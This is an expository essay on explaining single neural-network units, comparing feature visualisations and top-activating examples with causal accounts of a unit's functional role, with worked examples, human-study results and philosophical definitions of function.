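# Explaining a neural network unit by its functional role or by a visualisation

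## What a unit is and what an explanation of one could say

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic elements arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that encode an image or a text, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer gives the output, such as the class of the image or the next word of the text. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are right on the training data. Nobody decides what a particular element will do, and the field of research called interpretability tries to find out.

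Much of the research on explaining neural networks concerns single units. Researchers explain a unit by showing what activates it, often with a picture, or by stating what it contributes to the network's computation. Showing a picture of a wheel and calling the unit a "wheel detector" may do both, depending on what the unit is and what the phrase means.

### Units

The simplest element is the neuron. It receives a list of numbers x from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

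u(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, w · x is the sum of the products, and b is the constant, or bias. The value u(x) is the neuron's activation. The neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. The step that turns negative totals into zero is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit.

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example without a bias. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the activation is 0.666, nearly all of it from the last input. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its weighted sum is about −3.02 and its activation is zero.

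In the first layer of an image classifier, a neuron's input x is a patch of pixels. Among patches of equal overall strength, the one proportional to the weights w gives the highest activation, so the weights are a small picture of what the neuron responds to. In deeper layers, x is a list of other neurons' activations, so a reader can interpret the weights only by knowing what those earlier neurons respond to.

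The formula also leaves out the outgoing weights, by which later neurons multiply u(x). Two neurons in the same layer with the same w and b have the same activation on every input, even if one strongly affects half the next layer and the other has no effect on anything.

Researchers try to explain other parts of a network as well as neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network whose activation is a single number that depends on the input. This definition covers at least three cases besides neurons.

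A channel belongs to a convolutional network, a common design for images, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position of the image. This yields a map of activations instead of one number. (Some researchers call the whole map a neuron, others only a single position in it.) To get one number, a researcher reads the map at one position or averages over it. The weights between channels have a spatial layout too. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, in which a 5-by-5 grid of weights can connect one channel to a later one. Activity of the earlier channel at a given place in the grid excites the later channel if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

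A direction is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons natural things to study. Directions matter most in transformers, the design behind current language models, where each layer adds its result to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates the way ReLU singles out neurons, so a meaningful quantity may lie along any direction.

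The last case is the latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. It has two parts:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, turns the activations x into a longer list z, and each entry of z is a latent, computed with the same formula as a neuron. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, 768 numbers per image patch become 8,192 latents. The decoder uses z to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training penalises errors in x̂, and it penalises large values in z so that few latents fire on any one input. A latent's row of encoder weights determines when it fires, and its column of decoder weights is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Latents are partly products of the method. *From Approximation to Emergence*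 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating them as the one true set of parts, because if two features always occur together in the data, training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Researchers did this because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property common to all three and concluded that there was none. A unit can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. The same network has a dog-head unit that fires whether the dog faces left or right, but those are two views of one thing. The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons,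 so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large language models, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### From the input to the unit, and from the unit to the output

A unit divides the network's computation in two. Write s for the input to the whole network, a for the unit's activation, r(s) for the activations of all the other units in its layer, and y for the output. Then

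a = g(s)

y = h(a, r(s))

Oikarinen and colleagues split a network around a unit into two functions, g and h. The function g covers everything from the input up to the unit, and h covers everything after it, taking the rest of the layer as given. They note that most existing explanations of units describe only g. Their own work on grading explanations does the same, which they consider perhaps its most significant limitation. They think an ideal explanation would describe both functions, possibly in different words.

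The two call for different experiments. To learn about g, a researcher varies the input and records the activation. To learn about h, the researcher keeps the input as it is, sets the activation by hand and records what changes downstream. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, usually by setting a to zero. Steering raises a or fixes it at a chosen value. (With a direction, this means adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction.)

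Feucht and Bau describe several such experiments from Bau's earlier research. In a network that classifies scenes, ablating a single unit that responded to snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. In a network that generates pictures of churches, ablating twenty units that had seemed to correspond to trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from the output. The researchers could also steer the network by switching on "door" units at a chosen place in a picture. The network drew an extra door there if a door made sense, but drew nothing in the sky. An activation's effect depends on what the rest of the layer is doing, as the r(s) in the formula indicates, so an account of h that mentions only the unit will be incomplete.

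A unit's effects on intermediate layers are also worth knowing about. The function h runs through every later layer, and a unit's important effect may occur before the final output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how this can happen in language models, where a mechanism called attention determines which earlier words affect the processing of a later one. A latent can have a precise role in directing attention without matching any recognisable word, either among those that activate it or among those it makes more likely.

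Evidence about g is not by itself evidence about h. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. In their scheme, a correlation supports a claim about correlation, while a claim about what a component does needs an intervention on that component. A description that predicts which new texts will make a unit fire is a good description of when the unit fires, but it does not confirm that the unit has any causal role in what the model does next.

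### What "this unit detects wheels" might assert

Olah and colleagues give wheel detectors as an example of what one finds in the later layers of a vision model. Someone who says that a unit detects wheels could mean any of these:

- Wheels make it fire.
- Only wheels make it fire.
- Later units use its activation as a sign of wheels.
- It represents wheels.

That wheels make the unit fire is a causal claim about g, and showing that the unit fires on photographs of wheels is not enough to establish it. Most wheels in photographs are on cars, and most of those cars are on roads, so a unit that responded to tarmac would fire on most of the same photographs. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make the same point about a brain response to ripe apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red, a response to redness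 will look like a response to ripeness, so the experiment should vary colour and ripeness independently. For the wheel unit, that means testing it on wheels without roads and roads without wheels.

The claim that only wheels make the unit fire is also about g, but it can be false even if wheels do make the unit fire. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary unit that fires for pets. They test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it fires on the dogs and the cat.

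| Label for the unit | Share of pictures fitting the label that make it fire | Share of pictures that make it fire and fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 |

"Dog" is too narrow, but the middle column cannot show this because every dog makes the unit fire. "Animal" is too broad, which cannot be seen from the right-hand column, the only one available to someone who looks only at the pictures on which the unit fires most strongly. The label "car front" is too narrow for the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, because whiskers also make it fire.

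These shares treat firing as all or nothing. Pohl and colleagues offer graded measures based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about the feature gives what they call sensitivity, or how well one could infer the wheel from the activation. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about the response gives specificity, or how well one could infer the activation from the wheel. Neither measure matches a column of the table exactly, because both drop below 1 if the unit misses some wheels or fires at other things.

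The claim that later units use the activation as a sign of wheels is about h rather than g. InceptionV1 has a plausible example of such use. One of its later layers has a unit for cars, which wheel features excite when they are active at the bottom of its field of view and window features excite when they are active at the top. We would expect this if the network used wheels as evidence of a car.

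A unit could satisfy both claims about g and still fail here, for example if all its outgoing weights were close to zero. Pohl and colleagues consider the equivalent in a brain, an area that picks up stray activity from its neighbour and so carries information about ripeness, but has no part in the decision to eat the apple. They call the missing property functionality and argue that direct intervention is the strongest evidence for it. Their example is an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons that prefer one direction of motion, which biased monkeys' reports towards that direction. A unit could also fail in a less obvious way. Suppose that it fires only for wheels, but that the later units it excites are for clocks, coins and plates. The network would then be using it as a sign of roundness.

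Saying that the unit represents wheels is a claim about its content, which means the unit can be in error. If it fires in response to a round clock, that refutes the claim that only wheels make it fire, but the unit may still represent wheels and be misrepresenting the clock as one. Whether the response is an error depends on what gives a unit its content, and philosophers disagree about whether that is the things that cause it to fire or the way the rest of the system uses it.

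Researchers often treat these claims as one. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron for "blue" whose activation is high whenever the word occurs and close to zero otherwise, and manipulating it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. They conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. That conclusion seems reasonable to me only if all of these conditions hold, and a researcher who has looked at g alone has checked only some of them.

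A feature visualisation is an image that a computer adjusts until a chosen unit fires as strongly as possible. The calculation uses only g. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, and Olah and colleagues infer from this that the image establishes a causal link between what it shows and the unit's firing. So a picture of a wheel bears directly on whether wheels make the unit fire. Conclusions about how later units use the activation, or about what the unit represents, need a further premise, such as that training would not have kept a response to wheels unless later layers used it. The dispute is over whether any such premise is good enough to justify using the picture in place of the other three claims.

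## What a feature visualisation shows about a unit

A feature visualisation is calculated from the function g and from settings that a researcher chooses, and these settings affect the final image. Learning about a unit from its image therefore requires knowing how the search works and which parts of the image come from the settings.

### How the search works

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the method to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others. Its technical name is activation maximisation. Write a(x) for the activation of the unit on the image x. The aim is to find

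x* = argmax a(x)

that is, the image x* on which the activation is highest. This image is called the maximiser. There are far too many possible images to try them all, so the computer starts from an image of random noise, x₀, and improves it step by step. At each step it works out the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation:

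xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a/∂xₜ

The step size ε is small. Training a network uses the same calculus, but it changes the weights for given images, whereas this search changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. The search stops when the activation reaches a threshold or after a set number of steps.

The neuron from the previous section has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and its activation on the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 was 0.666. Because it reads the input directly, its gradient is the list of weights as long as it is firing. With ε = 0.1, one step changes the inputs to 0.234, 0.398 and 0.701, and the activation rises to about 0.780. Each further step adds the same multiple of the weights, so the input looks more and more like the weights. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers and changes from step to step, so the result is much harder to predict.

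A feature visualisation may not show the image that activates the unit most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the optimisation problem is non-convex, so the search may end on a local maximum, where every small change to the image lowers the activation but some quite different image might raise it further. The image researchers print as a unit's preferred image is therefore one strong stimulus that the search happened to reach.

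The researcher must also decide what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the method popular with *Feature Visualization* (2017). They mostly maximised a whole channel instead of one position in it, so an image scores higher if it repeats a pattern throughout. Twenty eyes in such an image therefore do not show that the unit counts eyes. Maximising one unit may also activate others in its layer even more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the output unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope. Maximising it tends to produce an image that also strongly activates the unit for "impala". To see what distinguishes the two, the researcher has to maximise the unit's activation relative to the rest of its layer.

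### What the researcher adds

If the search has no further constraints, it usually produces an image of fine-grained noise. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the search maximised the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier. The classifier labelled the resulting image a bell pepper, but no human would recognise one in it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute such noise partly to layers that skip over positions or pool them together, because these layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the cause.

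These noisy images are not errors in the calculation. The unit really does fire on them. Researchers exclude them because they want to know how the unit behaves on the kinds of images that occur in real life, and they do so by subtracting a penalty:

x* = argmax (a(x) − R(x))

R(x) is large for images that the researcher considers unnatural. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises noisy images heavily. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress legitimate fine detail such as sharp edges, so a smooth picture is not evidence that the unit prefers smooth things.

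A second technique is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps, and before each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes remain in the image. This reduces noise very well, but it would also hide a unit's dependence on exact alignment.

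They also had the search adjust the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up an image, rather than its pixels. They scaled these strengths so that the search moves as easily along the coarse patterns as along the fine ones. This does not change the maxima, but it can affect which one the search reaches. They could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also favours some kinds of picture over others.

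Learned priors have the strongest influence. Researchers train a second network, a generator G, to turn a short code h into a realistic image. They then search for the code that maximises a(G(h)), so the search can only reach images that G can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but if G hasn't learned to generate a dog's ear without a dog, the visualisation of a unit that responds to ears will show a whole dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede that with such a prior it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the related criticism that the simpler, hand-designed penalties may introduce biases of their own.

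Some of what appears in the finished picture is there because the penalty or the generator favoured it, not because it raised the activation. Some things that would have raised the activation are missing because the penalty counted against them.

### One picture or several

Even a good picture may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues report that searches that start from different noise images often end in similar pictures, so repeating the search does little to reveal the others.

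Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore computed several pictures at once and added a diversity term, a reward for being different from one another. To measure difference, they summarised each picture by how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together, which roughly captures its texture, and penalised similarity between these summaries. One unit in InceptionV1 shows why this is useful. Its single visualisation contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The authors revised their description to fur texture, and photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed it. (One of the photographs was of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.)

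According to "Feature Visualization", the diversity term, which rewards differences between the pictures, can make unrelated things such as eyes appear in them. If one picture in a set has eyes and the others do not, we can infer that the unit does not need eyes, but the diversity term may have produced the eyes that are there.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune varied the starting image instead. For a unit that stands for a class, they sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of that class into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started one search from each average. The unit for "grocery store" yielded rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop seen from the car park. The unit for "bell pepper" yielded red, yellow and green peppers in separate pictures,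 whereas earlier methods had tended to mix them.

However, the starting images come from the dataset, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters. In some cases, the starting image clearly influenced the result. The network ranked "custard apple" first for one "grocery store" picture and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second for both. The authors take this as a sign that their method recovers the real variety within the class, since many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit. That is fair, but a picture made for one unit is a poor guide to what distinguishes that unit if it activates another more strongly.

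### Top-activating examples

A simpler approach is to run a dataset of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most strongly, often the top nine. These top-activating examples require no penalty or generator, and each is an image the network could receive in practice. Researchers do the same for language models with passages of text.

The main weakness of dataset examples is that they may not separate what a unit responds to from what appears alongside it, as with wheels and tarmac. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit fires on a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The dataset may also lack images that would settle the question, and the top nine images may all show the same thing even if the unit responds to several. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider the first problem the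 main reason to optimise. In their view, optimisation separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies it, because the search favours adding a branch only if the branch increases the unit's activation.

Cropping can reduce the ambiguity without optimisation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers of vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, often respond to only one or a few patches. The whole photograph is then uninformative, so the researchers show the most strongly activating patches instead.

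Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that photographs have an advantage over optimisation, because a researcher can look at examples from the whole range of activations, including weak and middling ones. Optimisation generally produces only extreme examples.

It is also unclear what a coherent set of examples is evidence for. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with directions that had random weights, ranking held-out images by their activation along each. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a diagonal stroke, and a random direction's top images shared a round stroke at the upper right. Top photographs for units and random directions also shared features in AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. The researchers found the random directions as easy to interpret as the units.

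One plausible reason that random directions often seem interpretable is that a trained network gives similar images similar activations. The images that score highest along any one direction then tend to have similar activations, and so they look alike. If so, a shared theme among the top images does not show that the direction is dedicated to that theme, let alone that later layers use it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert cite later work by Bau, Zhou and others that found single units interpretable more often than random directions. They report that in their own experience, too, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units. A shared theme among a unit's top images would then be weak evidence that the unit is special, because many random directions would pass the same test.

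### What the authors claimed

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called optimisation "a powerful way to understand what a model is really looking for". Google Research (2017) went further in its announcement of their article, writing that the team could visualise what every neuron in the network detects. "Detects" can mean several things, but the method addresses only claims about what makes a unit fire.

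The article's own claims are more cautious. It states that feature visualisation will never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own, and presents it as a building block for use with other tools. It cites polysemantic units as a reason to doubt that neurons are the right parts to interpret, and the authors write that they have almost no clue how to choose meaningful directions. They still consider the method among the most promising in the field, and argue that its images, when checked against photographs, allow more precise predictions about what will activate a unit.

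### What a maximum fixes

An example with two units, each taking a single number x between 0 and 1 as input, shows how much we would know about a unit if the search found the true maximum and the penalties added nothing misleading.

u(x) = x

v(x) = max(0, 10x − 9)

Two ReLU neurons, u and v, each take an input x between 0 and 1. Neuron u has weight 1 and bias 0, and v has weight 10 and bias −9. Both reach their highest activation, 1, at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation would be the same for both. But u's activation rises steadily with x, while v's stays at zero until x exceeds 0.9. If all inputs are equally common, u fires on practically all of them, with an average activation of 0.5, and v fires on a tenth of them, with an average of 0.05.

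Top-activating examples would not distinguish u and v either. Wherever v fires, it ranks inputs in the same order as u, so with a large enough dataset both units would have the same top nine examples. Examples from the middle of the range, labelled with their activations, would show the difference.

The maximiser thus gives the unit's activation, g, on one input and an upper limit on its activation for all others. If the search stopped at a local maximum, the limit holds only for nearby inputs. The maximiser does not show how fast the activation falls as the input changes, where it reaches zero, or which other inputs produce, say, 70 per cent of the maximum. For the wheel detector, a maximiser that looks like a wheel is good evidence that some wheel-like pattern makes the unit fire, but much weaker evidence that only wheels do, because plates and clocks could produce any lower activation.

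Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this observation into a theorem. They suppose that a user receives the maximiser of a unit, its minimiser (the input with the lowest activation) and the activations at both, then uses some rule to predict the activation on any other input. Guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that, for many classes of functions, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, the class contains another unit with the same maximiser, minimiser and extreme values for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

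A third unit shows why. It climbs steeply to 0.99 at x = 0.1 and then rises slowly to 1, so like u and v it is lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1. At x = 0.5 its activation is just over 0.99 and v's is zero, so any single guess will be wrong by almost 0.5 for at least one of them. A second theorem covers the more modest aim of saying only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same two units show the problem, since at x = 0.5 the third unit is near its maximum and v is at its minimum.

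The negative results hold for arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks trained in the usual way to minimise average error, and functions that never decrease as an input grows. The user can predict the activation if the function is constant, or if it is a straight-line function of one input, since two points determine a line. If the user knows that the activation can change only slowly with the input, they can at least tell from the maximiser and minimiser which extreme the activation is closer to.

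Even when a function is just a weighted sum of two inputs, knowing where it is highest and lowest does not determine its other values. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) one equals 0.9 and the other 0.1. This is compatible with the earlier point that a first-layer neuron's preferred patch is a picture of its weights, because that point held only among patches of equal overall strength, whereas the theorem lets every input range freely from 0 to 1. So the maximiser can be very informative about a neuron if we already know that it computes a weighted sum of pixels. We have no such knowledge about a unit ten layers deep, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that reliable visualisation requires strong prior knowledge of the network.

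The theorem concerns guarantees, so it shows that misleading cases exist within each class but not how common they are among the units of real networks. It also doesn't account for what people know about photographs, which may help them make a sensible guess. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from its pictures.

### Whether people can predict activations from the pictures

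*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test this for units in a network's intermediate layers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activates it strongly, which they would get right 50 per cent of the time by guessing.

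In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials when the reference images were feature visualisations and in 92 per cent when they were photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72 per cent with visualisations and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on units the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones. With only one reference image, as in many publications, accuracy was 64 per cent for a visualisation and 73 per cent for a photograph.

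The visualisations give some information about when a unit fires, but less than the photographs that the authors included as a simple baseline. To the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage in a test about photographs, the authors reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural inputs. This reply is reasonable for prediction, but it doesn't address the claim that visualisations are better at isolating causes, because a participant could pass the test by noticing something that only accompanies the cause.

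In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy they placed the square where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it lowers it least. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face should be able to tell.

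The researchers tested each of five kinds of reference images on 50 crowd workers, who each completed 18 main trials. Two of them also did the task themselves, to gauge the performance of motivated experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% (68% in the abstract) | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
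| None | 60% | 62% |

Among the crowd workers, only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. Workers in that condition still scored well above 50 per cent, probably because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Two rules of this kind that ignore the unit altogether each scored 63 per cent: choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, and choosing the copy whose covered area has less contrast.

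The visualisations thus helped a little, but no more than the photographs they were supposed to improve on. The authors recognise that the test is crude. A fixed square cannot cover exactly the part of an image that drives a unit, and for most units people did only slightly better than chance whichever images they saw. A more precise intervention might still reveal a difference. But the main argument for optimising images was that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside it, and this experiment found no sign that people benefit from that separation.

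Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on a much larger scale. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs were more helpful than visualisations in every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret, and more accurate classifiers tended to have less helpful visualisations. The visualisations improved for a network trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to cause mistakes), but photographs were still much more helpful.

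They then ran a harder version of the task on two of the networks. The reference images stayed the same, but the photographs to choose between now came from slightly inside the extremes of the unit's range, at the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with visualisations and also dropped sharply with photographs. People learned little from images at the peak about inputs just below it, which is the practical counterpart of u and v. They considered whether the unit might respond to something different at these lower levels, which would make the task unfair. But the activations tail off smoothly with no separate cluster at the top, and they took this as a reason to expect the same behaviour throughout.

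### How the network processes the pictures

A visualisation might fail to help people because they misread it, or because it makes the unit fire in a way that photographs do not. Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence of the second possibility in an ordinary InceptionV1. They used the output units because each stands for a known class. At every layer, they measured how similar the activation pattern caused by a class's visualisation is to that caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

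The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza do. Similarity rose only in the last third. The paper accepts that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour and fine texture, but argues that it should at least match them in the middle and later layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. It concludes that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

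This seems to go a little beyond the measurement. Two images can differ in their overall pattern of activations and still share the few units that matter most for the class, and the study covered output units and one visualisation method. The result does undermine the inference from what drives a unit in a visualisation to what drives it in a photograph. A wheel may drive the unit in the visualisation, while a wheel in a photograph drives it through different earlier units, or hardly at all. The study also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while leaving its behaviour on photographs nearly unchanged.

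They still describe feature visualisation as a useful tool for analysing what a network has learned, but advise using it to explore, not to confirm, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples, which they say can be manipulated too. A researcher following this advice could use a picture to form the hypothesis that a unit detects wheels, but would have to test it in some other way. A later section covers whether pictures have any larger role.

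### Newer methods

Several recent methods try to bring the pictures closer to natural images. For a unit inside the network, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects the image patches that activate the unit most and records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed over those patches. It then adjusts an image until the image's own activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's activation. This discourages repetition, because an image full of repeated dog heads would have too many high activations. *VITAL* also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit for birds' beaks might include grass, because grass is common in photographs of birds.

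They report that people found the results easier to understand than those of earlier visualisation methods, though none of the methods, including their own, handled complex spatial arrangements well. Borowski and colleagues had set a different standard, that a visualisation should be more informative than plain photographs. The realism also has a drawback, because the patches come from the dataset and carry its correlations. The method therefore depends on the relevance estimates to separate the beak from the grass, which optimisation was meant to do.

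Other researchers generate the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and search for the prompt whose image makes the unit fire. *A Distributional View* argues that this approach loses information, especially for units inside the network, and proposes its own method, EnergyDPS. The worry about learned priors also applies here, since a modern generator can turn almost any prompt into a realistic picture.

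There is some evidence that optimised images also drive responses in the brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used the activations of a neural network to predict the responses of regions of the human visual system. They generated images to maximise the predicted responses, showed them to people in a brain scanner, and report that the method was effective. Running an artificial network is enough to check whether an image activates one of its units, whereas the brain scans tested a model's predictions. Like visualisations of artificial units, however, the results show only what drives a response.

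*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) illustrates this limit by comparing visualisations with steering in a diffusion model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and visualised its latents at different stages of image generation. For one latent, the visualisations clearly showed a human figure at two of the three stages where it was most active, and the dataset examples contained human figures in various artistic styles. Steering the model with this latent produced mostly uniform grey-blue images, which the researchers said gave no meaningful explanation of its function. The visualisations and dataset examples agreed on when the latent fires, but neither they nor the steering showed what the model uses it for.

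## What a unit's functional role is

A unit's functional role is what it contributes to the network's operations. Researchers and philosophers use the word "function" in at least four senses, and we may know a unit's function in one sense but little about its function in another. The differences are easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand.

### One unit in two networks

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and has one hidden neuron:

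h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The neuron fires only if both inputs are 1. One network uses it directly as the output:

y = h₁

This network computes AND, because y is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Another network contains the same neuron, but its output also receives the two inputs:

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h₁

This network computes XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | AND output | AND output with h₁ ablated | XOR output | XOR output with h₁ ablated |
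|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In both networks h₁ has the same weights, bias and activation on every input. Its best input is (1, 1) in both, so a perfect visualisation, or any other input-side description, would also be the same. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues is about how little a visualisation reveals of g, the function from the input to the unit. Here we know g completely and still cannot tell which network h₁ belongs to.

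In the AND network, h₁ indicates that both inputs are on, and the output equals h₁. In the XOR network, adding the inputs gives the right answer except at (1, 1), where the sum is 2 and h₁ cancels it. Ablating h₁ changes the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 0 in the AND network and from 0 to 2 in the XOR network.

It is also reasonable to say that h₁ does the same job in both networks, signalling that both inputs are on, and that only the use of the signal differs. An account of either network then has to describe that use separately, and predicting what ablating h₁ will do requires knowing how the signal is used.

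### Four senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. In this sense, the function of h₁ is its formula, which is the same in both networks. Oikarinen and colleagues use the word this way. They aim to understand the function of individual units, and they define a good explanation as a human-interpretable approximation of the mapping from the network's input to the unit's activation.

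Philosophers of science usually take a component's functional role to be what it contributes to the abilities of the whole system. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that the main scientific use of statements about function is to explain how a system manages to do what it does. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had assumed instead that saying what the heart does for the body explains why the body has a heart. Cummins's example is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine can complete a simpler task and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whichever of them we cite to explain what the line can do.

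His definition makes this precise. Let x be part of a system s, and let A be an analysis of how s is able to do ψ. Relative to A, the function of x in s is to do φ if x is able to do φ in s and A adequately explains the system's ability to do ψ partly by citing x's ability to do φ. For the XOR network, ψ is telling whether exactly one input is on. On this analysis, the network adds the inputs, detects when both are on, and subtracts 2 when they are. The function of h₁ is to detect when both inputs are on so that the network can subtract 2.

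Other philosophers tie function to history. According to *Functional explanation*, Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that an item's function is F if the item is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of its being there. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, gives a more demanding account of what she calls proper functions. An item with a proper function comes from a line of copies that survived because some trait of the earlier copies had an effect that rivals without the trait lacked, and that effect is the item's proper function. The heart's proper function is to pump, because ancestors whose hearts pumped left more descendants, while the sound of the heartbeat played no such part.

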